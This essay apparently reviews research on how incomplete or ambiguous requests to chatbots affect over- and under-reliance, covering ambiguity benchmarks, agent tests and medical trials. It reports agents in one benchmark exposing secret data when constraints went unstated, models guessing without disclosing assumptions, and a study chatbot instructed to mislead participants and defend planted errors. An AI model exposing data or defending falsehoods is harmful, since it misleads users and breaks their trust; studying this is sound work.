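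How a misreading is classified depends largely on what information the ideal user has. If it includes the flat's location, the ideal user knows that an unqualified "two months" is probably wrong in Edinburgh and rejects it, so the real tenant's mistake counts as a discrimination loss. If a researcher has only the question and the reply, the ideal user always accepts the answer because it is right 70% of the time, and the tenant appears to have made no mistake. Neither result seems quite fair to a tenant who knows where they live but not that it affects the answer.

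The framework also assumes a choice between two answers. A real tenant could accept half of a reply or ask a follow-up question.

### An answer key for the wrong question

All these calculations require someone to decide which answers are right. If the tenant in Edinburgh first guesses 28 days, then changes the answer to two months after seeing the chatbot's reply, whether the change counts as misplaced reliance depends on which answer the answer key lists as correct.

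| | Scored against English law | Scored against the tenant's intent |
|---|---|---|
| First guess, 28 days | Wrong | Right |
| Chatbot's answer, two months | Right | Wrong |
| Final answer, two months | Right | Wrong |
| Verdict | Correct reliance on the AI | Incorrect reliance on the AI |
| Effect on the measures | Raises relative AI reliance | Lowers relative self-reliance |

Scoring against the English key counts a harmful change of mind as an improvement, and a tenant who kept to 28 days would count as under-relying. This is worse than ordinary measurement error because it biases the results in one direction. The more often a chatbot answers for England without saying so, and the more often people believe it, the better they appear to do.

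To address this, researchers could record each person's circumstances and purpose before they see a reply, then score their use of the reply against that record. This would work for the tenant, because the flat's location is fixed. It is harder when people discover what they want along the way, as Subramonyam and colleagues expect them to in writing tasks. Someone might ask for a funny toast, read a touching one and decide that it is better. A researcher who scored them against their original purpose would record this as misuse, probably wrongly.

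Some requests have no single correct answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that this may be true of personal and moral questions. Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance on event plans by how closely people's text resembled the AI's, which doesn't require a correct answer. But similarity shows only how much of the AI's text people used, not whether they should have used it.

### Would people notice a bad answer?

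In the invented example, misuses equal the number of misread requests multiplied by the rate at which people accept misread answers, or 30 × 0.6 = 18. The same rule holds for any set of requests:

Misuses = requests × share misread × share of misread answers accepted

A remedy can lower one factor and raise another. Suppose that training in prompting cuts misreadings from 30 to 20, but greater trust leads people to accept 95% of the replies based on a misreading, up from 60%. Misuses then rise from 18 to 19. They would fall only if people accepted fewer than 90% of those replies.

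A warning could have the opposite effect. If it cut acceptance of misread answers to 40% but doubled needless rejections to 20%, there would be 12 misuses and 14 needless rejections, and total mistakes would rise from 25 to 26. The warning might still be worthwhile, because a misuse could cost a month's rent, while a needless rejection might add only a few minutes of searching. A similar calculation applies to whether a chatbot's clarifying question is worth the delay.

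The argument that unclear requests cause misuse is weakest on how often people accept the replies they get. Subramonyam and colleagues say that vague prompts may produce generic, irrelevant or off-topic replies, but people may notice these and throw them away. Someone who wants a toast for Taylor with golf jokes and gets three paragraphs of platitudes can see that the jokes are missing. The vague prompt would then waste time without causing over-reliance.

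This objection is fairly persuasive when a vague request concerns something the user can judge. Even then, someone who doesn't know what a good toast contains may accept the platitudes, though that may be the right choice if they only need an adequate toast.

The argument that users will notice a generic reply and rely on it less is much less persuasive when the request is missing a fact, because a reply such as "two months" does not look generic. An almost complete request can therefore do more harm than a very vague one. Researchers who want to test the argument should compare acceptance rates for different kinds of unclear request instead of treating vagueness as a single scale.

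The mix of obvious and subtle misreadings also affects how much a remedy can reduce misuse. Suppose 15 of the 30 misreadings are obvious and people accept 30% of them, while the other 15 are subtle and people accept 90%, for the same total of 18 misuses. If better prompts remove all the obvious misreadings, misreadings fall by half, but misuses fall by only a quarter, from 18 to 13.5. The average acceptance rate rises from 60% to 90%, even though nobody has become more trusting.

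An unclear request can also lead to under-reliance when the answer is visibly poor. Tankelevitch and colleagues point out that a user who gets a bad result has trouble telling whether the prompt was unclear, the system is weak at the task or the output was poor by chance. A user who wrongly blames the system may stop using it for work it could have done well. A study that counted only accepted errors would miss this effect.

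## Tests of models on requests with missing information

A researcher could test how a chatbot handles the tenant's question by sending it twice, once with the words "in Edinburgh" and once without, and comparing the replies. Most tests of unclear requests do this on a larger scale. Researchers take complete tasks with known answers, remove some of the information or make it vague, and measure how the model's accuracy and behaviour change. A few tests instead add missing details to questions that were originally unclear.

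*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* gives the design as a formula, which in words is:

Effect of an omission = average of (score of the answer to the shortened request − score of the answer to the complete request)

Both scores measure how well the answer meets the complete request, so "two months" counts as wrong if the original question mentioned Edinburgh. This is somewhat harsh, since nothing in the shortened question suggests Scotland.

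No person reads the answers in these tests. The results can help estimate how often a model misreads a request and whether it discloses its guess, but not how many people leave out necessary details or act on the answer.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous. A question like "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the answer differs for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Each model answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each was ambiguous.

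Eight of the ten models correctly identified roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous. When asked to answer the ambiguous questions instead, seven models answered more than 95% of them, and no model asked for clarification more than 4.9% of the time.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
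|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous but also 62% of the clear ones, and Qwen2.5-14B flagged both kinds about equally often. The results for clear questions weaken the paper title's implication that models detect ambiguity but don't report it. A chatbot that asked for clarification whenever GPT-4o detected ambiguity would do so for most clear questions.

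The finding that the models rarely asked for clarification is better supported, although the researchers told them to answer directly, which may have discouraged them from asking. Su and Cardie attribute the low rate mainly to training that rewards direct answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it did so slightly more for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones.

The test also has no category for answers that state an assumption. "In the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn" counts as a plain answer, just like "Aileen Quinn", because it contains no question. The results therefore show that models rarely asked questions, but not how often they guessed without stating their assumption.

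Su and Cardie then repeated both tests with Wikipedia passages attached to each question. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and no model's rate rose. GPT-4o also recognised only 62% of the ambiguous questions, down from 80%. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. If so, web search could make a model less likely to ask the tenant for the missing information, because an official page about England would make the question look answerable.

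### Models released in 2026

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 were already old when this paper came out in May 2026. In other tests, newer models asked clarifying questions more often, but mostly when the request gave very little detail.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tested GPT-5.4 and two smaller models as research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. When the researchers removed every important detail, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 12.6% to 18.1% of cases, depending on the set of questions. When they removed only the scope, such as the period, the population or the place (like the tenant's missing country), it asked in at most 1.7%. It stated an assumption in 5% to 43% of those cases and otherwise gave no sign of noticing the gap.

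The reports missed what users needed but were still well sourced. Removing all the detail from the requests cut GPT-5.4's score on one set of questions from 0.61 to 0.22. On the other two sets, the share of its citations that supported the text hardly changed (71% before and 69% after). Some of the drop in score probably comes from replies that only asked a question, since these had not yet met any of the user's needs. But DR Tulu, one of the smaller agents, misread a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy when the mention of the operation was removed. Its report was largely about people who were coughing up blood, and a user who checked the citations might well have found them sound.

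*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on access logs. The researchers removed the goal, the context or the constraints, or made them vague. They ran five models, including two from the GPT-5.6 family, in each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its context and lets it use tools. The table shows averages over all 20 combinations of model and harness.

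| What was unclear | Finished the work | Kept to the rules | Did both | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal, blurred | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context, blurred | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints, blurred | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
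| Constraints, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. This makes the results for missing goals look worse than they are.

Missing constraints are the most worrying case for reliance, because the user would receive finished work that looked fine but broke rules the prompt had left out. The agents finished the work as often as with full instructions, but they broke the unstated rules nearly every time and hardly ever asked about them. In one combination of model and harness, the agent completed the task and exposed secret or internal data in 119 of 141 runs. The 0% largely follows from how the researchers set up the test, and it is a bit unfair to fault a model for breaking a rule that nobody mentioned.

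In both tests, models asked the most clarifying questions when a request had too little information for them to start. They asked the fewest when they could produce a plausible answer anyway, even though users most need the questions then.

How often the models asked questions also depended on the harness. They asked in an average of 26.6% of the unclear runs in NullClaw, but in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A claim about how often a particular model asks questions therefore means little unless it specifies the product the model was running in.

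In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test of coding models, nearly all models, including GPT-5, asked fewer clarifying questions than the task needed. More reasoning does not seem to help, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with its "thinking" mode on. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than most, but many of its questions did not address the key ambiguities.

Models change faster than these tests do. For example, Huang, Li and colleagues polished their paper with GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model they tested.

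### Putting the missing details back

Models may do badly on unclear questions because those questions are also harder in other ways. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, tried to isolate the effect of missing information. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, sort 3,824 questions from four well-known benchmarks. It classed 15.9% of TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of FRAMES questions as underspecified. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the underspecified questions to make them complete, and each model answered the questions the other had rewritten.

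GPT-4o's scores, which measure word overlap with the official answers, rose by 8 to 20 percentage points. Gemini's rose by 9 to 11 points on three benchmarks and fell by 1.6 points on TriviaQA.

These gains are an upper bound because the rewriting models could see the official answers and add exactly the detail that led to them. Software could not do this for a real user whose intent it did not know. The rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, but they could still have hinted at them.

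The figures of 16% and 53% are also rough. The classifier agreed with expert labels on only 77% of a carefully checked set, and some of the failures the paper lists look more like faulty answer keys. For the question in the paper's title, which comes from a 2019 dataset, the official answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City. "The Championship" is English football's second division, and Manchester City was playing in the first division in 2019, so GPT-4o's reading may be the better one. Another question asks for the code name of a landing barge, but the official answer, "Operation Neptune", is the name of a naval operation. Rewriting a question to match a wrong answer raises the model's score, but doesn't show that the model misunderstood the original question.

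Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions that people had asked on Korean online forums, each with at least one image. They paired each question with a more explicit version. For example, the explicit version of "Are there more besides those 3 baby dragons?" named the game, Genshin Impact, and the quest.

The explicit versions of the questions raised six models' scores by 8 to 22 points. GPT-5 went from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search raised GPT-5's score on the original questions to about 55.6%, which is below its score on the explicit questions without search.

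But Choi and colleagues had the rewriter add information from the image to the question, as well as what people had left unsaid. The person who asked about the dragons had supplied a screenshot, so a model that failed to recognise the game had missed information already in the request. Some of the gain therefore came from making up for weak image recognition, which may be why small models benefited most. The researchers had also discarded questions that were easy for three earlier models, so the gains on ordinary questions could be smaller.

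### Ten samples, one reading

A system has to detect that information is missing before it can ask for it. One popular method is to send a model the same request several times. If the answers differ, the request probably has more than one reading, and the system should ask which one the user meant. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, examined whether this works for programming.

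The researchers used ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of 378 short Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs per task, which the researchers ran on the same inputs. All ten of a model's programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. The paper calls this "semantic collapse".

Collapse is a problem when the model settles on a reading the user did not intend. On 23% to 55% of the tasks, all ten programs agreed and were wrong, compared with about 10% under the original wording. For example, one task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests showed that the intended answer was the largest whole number. Many programmers would probably have made the same guess as Claude.

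Taking more samples helps, but slowly. Suppose that each new program has a probability ε of departing from the model's usual behaviour. The chance that k programs in a row all show the usual behaviour is:

(1 − ε)^k

With ε = 0.26 and k = 10, this is about 0.05. Ten matching programs are therefore not enough to rule out a one-in-four chance that the next one will differ, at 95% confidence. Showing that ε is below 0.01 with the same confidence takes about 300 matching programs per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the full set with Claude Sonnet 4.5, against about $1.30 for one program per task. With 25 programs per task, all the programs still behaved the same way on 24% to 62% of the tasks.

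Even unlimited sampling can only show how the model tends to answer. A chatbot that tells the tenant "two months" ten times out of ten has a strong tendency to assume the flat is in England, but its consistency is no evidence that the flat is there.

Unclear wording did much less harm on two other sets of tasks, whose descriptions included sample inputs and outputs. It cut the share of Claude's programs that were correct by 2 to 5 percentage points, compared with 36 to 67 points on the main set. An example can apparently supply much of the information that the wording leaves out.

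### Medical advice before questions

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, object that tests of medical LLMs usually begin with a case that a doctor has already organized. A patient might instead begin with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". They use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between the patient's concern and a usable description of the problem.

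The researchers wrote four cases in which a patient opens with a vague or harmless-sounding message and reveals more serious facts later. In July 2026 they tested the cases on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, all three models suggested home care, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, so they could have had ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication.

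The models' replies were less careless than this suggests. Eight of the 12 first replies included at least three questions relevant to urgency, often alongside the advice. All three models also identified the danger once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin. Hua and colleagues worry that a patient will read the advice about bland food, feel reassured and close the chat before reaching the questions. This is plausible, but the test could not show whether it happens because a scripted patient always sends the next message.

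A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the nine cases of early advice to zero. It was less successful at getting the models to ask the right question. In a second version of the vomiting case, another model played the patient and gave medical facts only when asked. Diabetes came up before the scripted disclosure in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it.

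The study tested each model once on each of four cases, without human clinicians for comparison, so it can show that this pattern occurs but not how common it is. Real patients may also leave out different facts, which experiments with people could test.

### Details that arrive later

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) found that supplying a missing detail in the next message often fails to fix the problems caused by leaving it out.

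"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. He therefore gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before the last piece, which mentions the melting, will get three hours and then have to abandon that answer.

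Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% when models got the whole instruction to 65% when they got it in pieces. The abstract gives the average drop as 39%, which is hard to reconcile with those figures unless it averages the losses differently. The models' best attempts became only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. Laban and Hayashi attribute the problem to models answering too early, making wrong assumptions about missing details and then relying too heavily on their earlier answers.

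This is a reason for a model to ask a clarifying question rather than guess and be corrected. The user supplies the missing fact in the second message either way, but a model that asked first has given no wrong answer that could influence its next one. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* provides some support for this. In one of its tests, models had to ask for the missing facts in arithmetic problems over several turns. GPT-5-mini did as well as when it could request everything at once, and Gemini 3 Flash did nearly as well, but some smaller models got much worse as the number of missing facts grew.

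Later studies have mostly reproduced the loss, but its size has varied. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, simulated 1.5 million conversations in which ten models answered factual questions, usually with a document search. Scores fell by an average of 11.7% in relative terms when the search used all of the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. For some search methods, much of the loss appeared when the question was reworded, before it was split across messages. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports a much larger drop on coding tasks, from 78% to 28%, for a small model, Qwen3-4B.

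The models probably do not simply lack the ability. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) described the problem as a breakdown in communication between user and model, and reduced it by adding a step that turns the user's messages into explicit instructions. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced it by training models to keep a short running memory of the conversation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) concludes that training a model on its own answers to fully specified requests can largely close the gap. Extra reasoning when answering may help less. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), where the user's aims change during the conversation, GPT-5.1 did no better overall in its reasoning mode.

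The simulated users are a weak point in this research. Laban and Hayashi found errors in fewer than 5% of the conversations they inspected, but *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), which uses the same set-up, reports that the simulated user sometimes changed or dropped details while rephrasing them. After checking for this, the researchers excluded 3 of 23 maths problems and 6 of 25 coding problems because the messages no longer contained enough information to solve them. Laban and Hayashi argue that their own figures are probably too low, because real users are less orderly than simulated ones and may never supply all the facts.

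### Deleted details and forgotten ones

In most of these tests, a researcher or another model decided what to leave out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tried to copy the omissions people make in real use. Three junior researchers used a research agent for their own work for two weeks and rephrased their questions until they were satisfied with the answers. They added information to 176 of the 203 questions they had to rephrase. The first version lacked scope in 45% of those cases, precise terminology in 37% and preferences about the answer in 33%.

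A model then made the same kinds of deletions in other questions. GPT-4o correctly distinguished the resulting questions from people's own first attempts 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, only slightly better than chance.

The deletions therefore look natural, but they may be too severe. Only 21% of the researchers' first attempts lacked more than one kind of information, while the harshest version of the test removes every kind at once. That version produced the 65% fall in GPT-5.4's score, from 0.61 to 0.22. Removing only the scope cut the same score by 24% and made no significant difference on a second set of questions. Some missing details did not affect the score. The answer to one question about a skin disease still got full marks without the words "moderate-to-severe" in the question.

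The gaps in the Korean forum questions are more realistic, because people wrote the questions when they wanted to know something. But they wrote for other people, who could ask them to clarify. Someone who expects an immediate answer from a chatbot might include more detail, or less.

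## Experiments with people who write their own prompts

People who write their own prompts choose what to leave out and then what to do with the reply. Early research looked mainly at how they write the prompts. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched ten people with no AI expertise try to improve a chatbot built on GPT-3 by editing its instructions. The participants tried ideas as they occurred to them rather than testing systematically, tended to instruct the chatbot as they would a person, and generalised too readily from a single success or failure.

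People who judge a prompt by a single reply could easily rely on answers they shouldn't. They may see one sensible-looking reply and conclude that the prompt was good enough, as the tenant might after reading "two months". But these participants were designing a chatbot rather than seeking answers for themselves, and GPT-3 is now very old. A much larger medical experiment provides better evidence because it recorded what people asked, what the chatbot replied and what the people finally decided.

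### A medical trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine they were ill. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

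The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition from a list compiled by four other doctors. The models answered correctly in 94.9% of cases when they received the full scenario and the same question. People using the models answered correctly in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition, but that still implies a success rate below about 48%.

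The chatbots made no significant difference to where people decided to seek help. About 43% of all participants chose the right course of action, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

### Where the right answers went missing

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see where the right answers dropped out.

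| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Participant named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

On average, the success rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. So more than half of the total drop came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

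Missing information probably explains much of the drop during the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 of the opening messages left out necessary information. Only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. With only 30 transcripts, the true share of incomplete opening messages could plausibly be between about 36% and 70%.

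One participant whose scenario described gallstones did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In another scenario, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Emergency care was the correct advice because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent responses to similar messages. But only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, so the case also shows how much one missing detail can matter. Even without that detail, the other symptoms were alarming enough that GPT-4o should have recommended emergency care.

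Some failures had other causes. One chatbot gave a participant part of a US phone number and then, in the same conversation, told them to call Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. Everyone in the trial lived in the UK. This resembles the tenant's problem, except that the mismatch between the two countries could alert the user that something is wrong.

Several participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot was likely to discuss. When the models worked alone, the researchers asked them directly for the relevant conditions, which was a much easier question. Part of the 26-point drop therefore comes from what people asked rather than which symptoms they left out. A narrow question is also a fault in the request, but adding symptoms might not fix it.

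### Correct suggestions that people left out

The larger drop came after the conversation, when the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition and the person did not use it. This looks like under-reliance, which does not fit the argument that unclear requests lead people to accept bad answers.

The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on it. If they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random, about 34% of their choices would have been right, so their judgment added very little. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this looks more like poor discrimination than a generally low level of reliance.

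The scoring also makes under-reliance easier to see than over-reliance. Participants were scored as correct if they named a right condition, even if they also named wrong ones. Someone who copied every condition the chatbot mentioned would have been scored as correct about 69% of the time, twice as often as the actual participants. A real patient who took every suggestion equally seriously might be frightened for no reason or seek the wrong treatment.

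Some participants may also have left out suggestions without rejecting them. The question asked for the conditions relevant to their decision, and a person paid £2.25 for the whole task may have typed only one condition and moved on.

A rough calculation suggests how much better prompts could have helped. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, and at most half of those led to a correct final answer:

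0.69 × 0.50 ≈ 0.345

If fuller prompts had raised the 69% to the 95% that the models achieved alone, but people had still used only half of the correct suggestions, the final figure would have been about 48%. If people had kept the same prompts but used every correct suggestion, it would have been 69%. On these assumptions, using every correct suggestion would have helped more than writing fuller prompts.

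The assumptions may understate the benefit of better prompts. If a user mentions only a headache, the model may list several possible causes, and the user then has to choose among them. Given the full story, it might have named one cause and explained why it fitted. Incomplete prompts may therefore also have contributed to the loss after the conversation. The trial cannot settle this because the researchers did not vary how much people told the chatbot. People who wrote fuller messages may also have known more about health or taken the task more seriously, so comparing them with the others would not isolate the effect of the prompt.

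The models' own mistakes mattered more when participants chose where to seek help, the decision that would most directly affect a patient. Even with the full scenario, the models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, about 13 percentage points more than the participants did. If participants had given the models every detail and followed their advice, more than four in ten would still have chosen the wrong course of action. Most of the errors in this decision did not come from participants misreading the models' answers.

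People who used GPT-4o were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition and no better at choosing where to go, yet after the trial they were more likely to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes. Two participants in the transcripts seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Newer models and systems that take a history

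Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now well behind the best available. Newer models would probably do better when given the scenarios directly, but the old ones already scored about 95% at naming conditions, so they had little room to improve there. To help people name conditions, newer models would have to get more information from them or present suggestions more clearly. Better medical knowledge could still help people choose where to go for care.

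In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers answers the complaint that the models are out of date by arguing that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. That is weaker evidence than a repeat of the trial would be. The July 2026 test by Hua and colleagues used newer models, but its patients were scripted. Simulated patients are a poor substitute for people, since in the Oxford-led trial they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did.

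The best evidence that missing information matters comes from a trial of chatbots that interview people about their symptoms. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. The users described their own symptoms rather than those in a scenario. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked follow-up questions.

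The four interviewing versions were an average of 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one, and each was individually more accurate. Versions that followed the standard questions doctors learn in training included the right diagnosis in their top five 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for versions that chose their own questions, but this difference was not significant. Having the chatbot ask questions seems to matter more than having it follow a particular list.

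This result supports the claim that people leave out information that would improve the answer, and random assignment makes it more convincing than the 30 transcripts. But the accuracy figures are based on the 1,228 participants, a minority, who reported a diagnosis from a health professional. They also measure the accuracy of the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses, not what people believed or did after reading it. Bean and colleagues found that people chose poorly from an average of two suggestions, so many people could still pick the wrong diagnosis from a good list of five.

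Breda and colleagues attribute the gap in the earlier medical trial largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from laypeople. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) similarly attribute it to users' difficulty in providing context. Their paper, *Towards Better Health Conversations*, found that people preferred a chatbot that sought more context. But most of the loss came after a relevant condition had appeared in the conversation, which neither explanation covers. A system that asks excellent questions could still fail at that point.

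A trial in China might help separate these problems. According to a copy of its registration on Syfrah (2025), it planned to enrol 6,360 people. Each would read one of 48 short medical cases, guess the cause, and then use either DeepSeek or a search engine before answering again. With the first guesses, researchers could calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which they could not do in the British trial. The trial finished in July 2025, but the registration describes only the design.

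One of its exclusion rules could bias the results in the chatbot's favour. The researchers planned to exclude people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six minutes, but people in the search group only if they finished in under three. The fastest chatbot users are probably the ones who type a few words and accept the first reply, so the rule may remove the behaviour that matters here.

### What people do with planted errors

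Medical trials show little about how over-reliance happens from moment to moment. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people, mostly students, while they worked with a version of GPT-4 instructed to mislead them.

The participants had three kinds of task, each with a limit of 15 minutes. They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had prepared a wrong ranking for the survival task, 11 errors for the summary and 20 for the trip. For example, in the article, sneezing flushes out particulates, but the chatbot's summary changed "particulates" to "cells". If a participant questioned an error, the chatbot defended it.

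For the summary and trip tasks, over-reliance was the share of planted errors that remained in the person's final work. For the survival task, it was how much worse the person's ranking was with the chatbot than without it.

Software grouped similar sequences of actions, and the researchers looked for groups with especially high or low over-reliance scores. In the trip-planning task, people who relied too much on the AI often pasted five or six passages within a minute, sometimes whole paragraphs, and changed little. People who relied on it less pasted one to three passages and then edited some of them. In the article and trip tasks, some groups with low over-reliance began by reading the instructions carefully, but no group with high over-reliance did.

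Some participants with low scores described forming a plan before they used the chatbot. One had "a rough outline in my mind", and another imagined travelling to Copenhagen. This fits the envisioning account, but it doesn't prove that planning helps. The researchers did not tell anyone whether to plan, and careful people may both plan more and check more.

People also differed in what they asked for. In the survival task, one person with low over-reliance asked what conditions were like on the moon and used the answer to make their own ranking. Some people with high over-reliance asked for the ranking itself and copied it into the form. Their request was arguably clearer, since it specified exactly what they had to produce, but a clear request can still lead to over-reliance if it asks the chatbot to make the whole judgment.

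A smaller group paused over the survival task, typed and deleted text in the chat window, and then accepted the chatbot's answer anyway. Only nine people did this, but it suggests that hesitating offers little protection when the chatbot can give a plausible defence of its answer. A follow-up question may work better when the chatbot has misread the prompt. If the tenant hesitated and asked "Is that true in Scotland?", the chatbot would have new information and would probably change its answer, whereas Liu and colleagues had instructed their chatbot to keep to the error.

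The study's design encouraged reliance on the chatbot. Participants had to use it, had too little time to work comfortably without it, and had been warned that they might lose some of their pay if they did not take the work seriously. The results are therefore more useful for seeing what over-reliance looks like than for estimating how common it is.

They also provide no evidence that unclear prompts cause it. The researchers did not vary how clear the requests were, and they planted the errors in advance, so someone who wrote a perfect prompt would have received much the same misinformation. The errors were false statements rather than misreadings of the request, so people could catch them by checking the article or searching the web.

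### How errors affect later use

People can respond to a chatbot's mistakes by using it less. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 577 US adults and a tool that turned written descriptions into diagrams. Each participant first watched the tool make ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

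Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. They would earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and wrote a prompt. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think using the tool is worth. Someone who expected a 90% chance of success and cared only about the money should bid $0.45.

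| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of an attempt at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People who saw more failures bid less, as the researchers expected. But the average bid fell by only $0.06 between one failure and five, while the value of an attempt fell by $0.20, assuming the success rate stayed the same. People who had seen a fairly reliable tool bid much less than its record seemed to justify, which looks like under-reliance. Whether the failures had been on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

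Participants may have bid low because they doubted their own ability to write prompts, even if they trusted the tool. The ten demonstrations used prompts that someone else had supposedly written, whereas participants would have to write their own. The researchers allowed for this in a separate question about difficulty, which included the answer that the tool could do the task but the participant could not figure out the prompt. Writing a prompt also takes effort, which would make the chance they were bidding on worth less to them.

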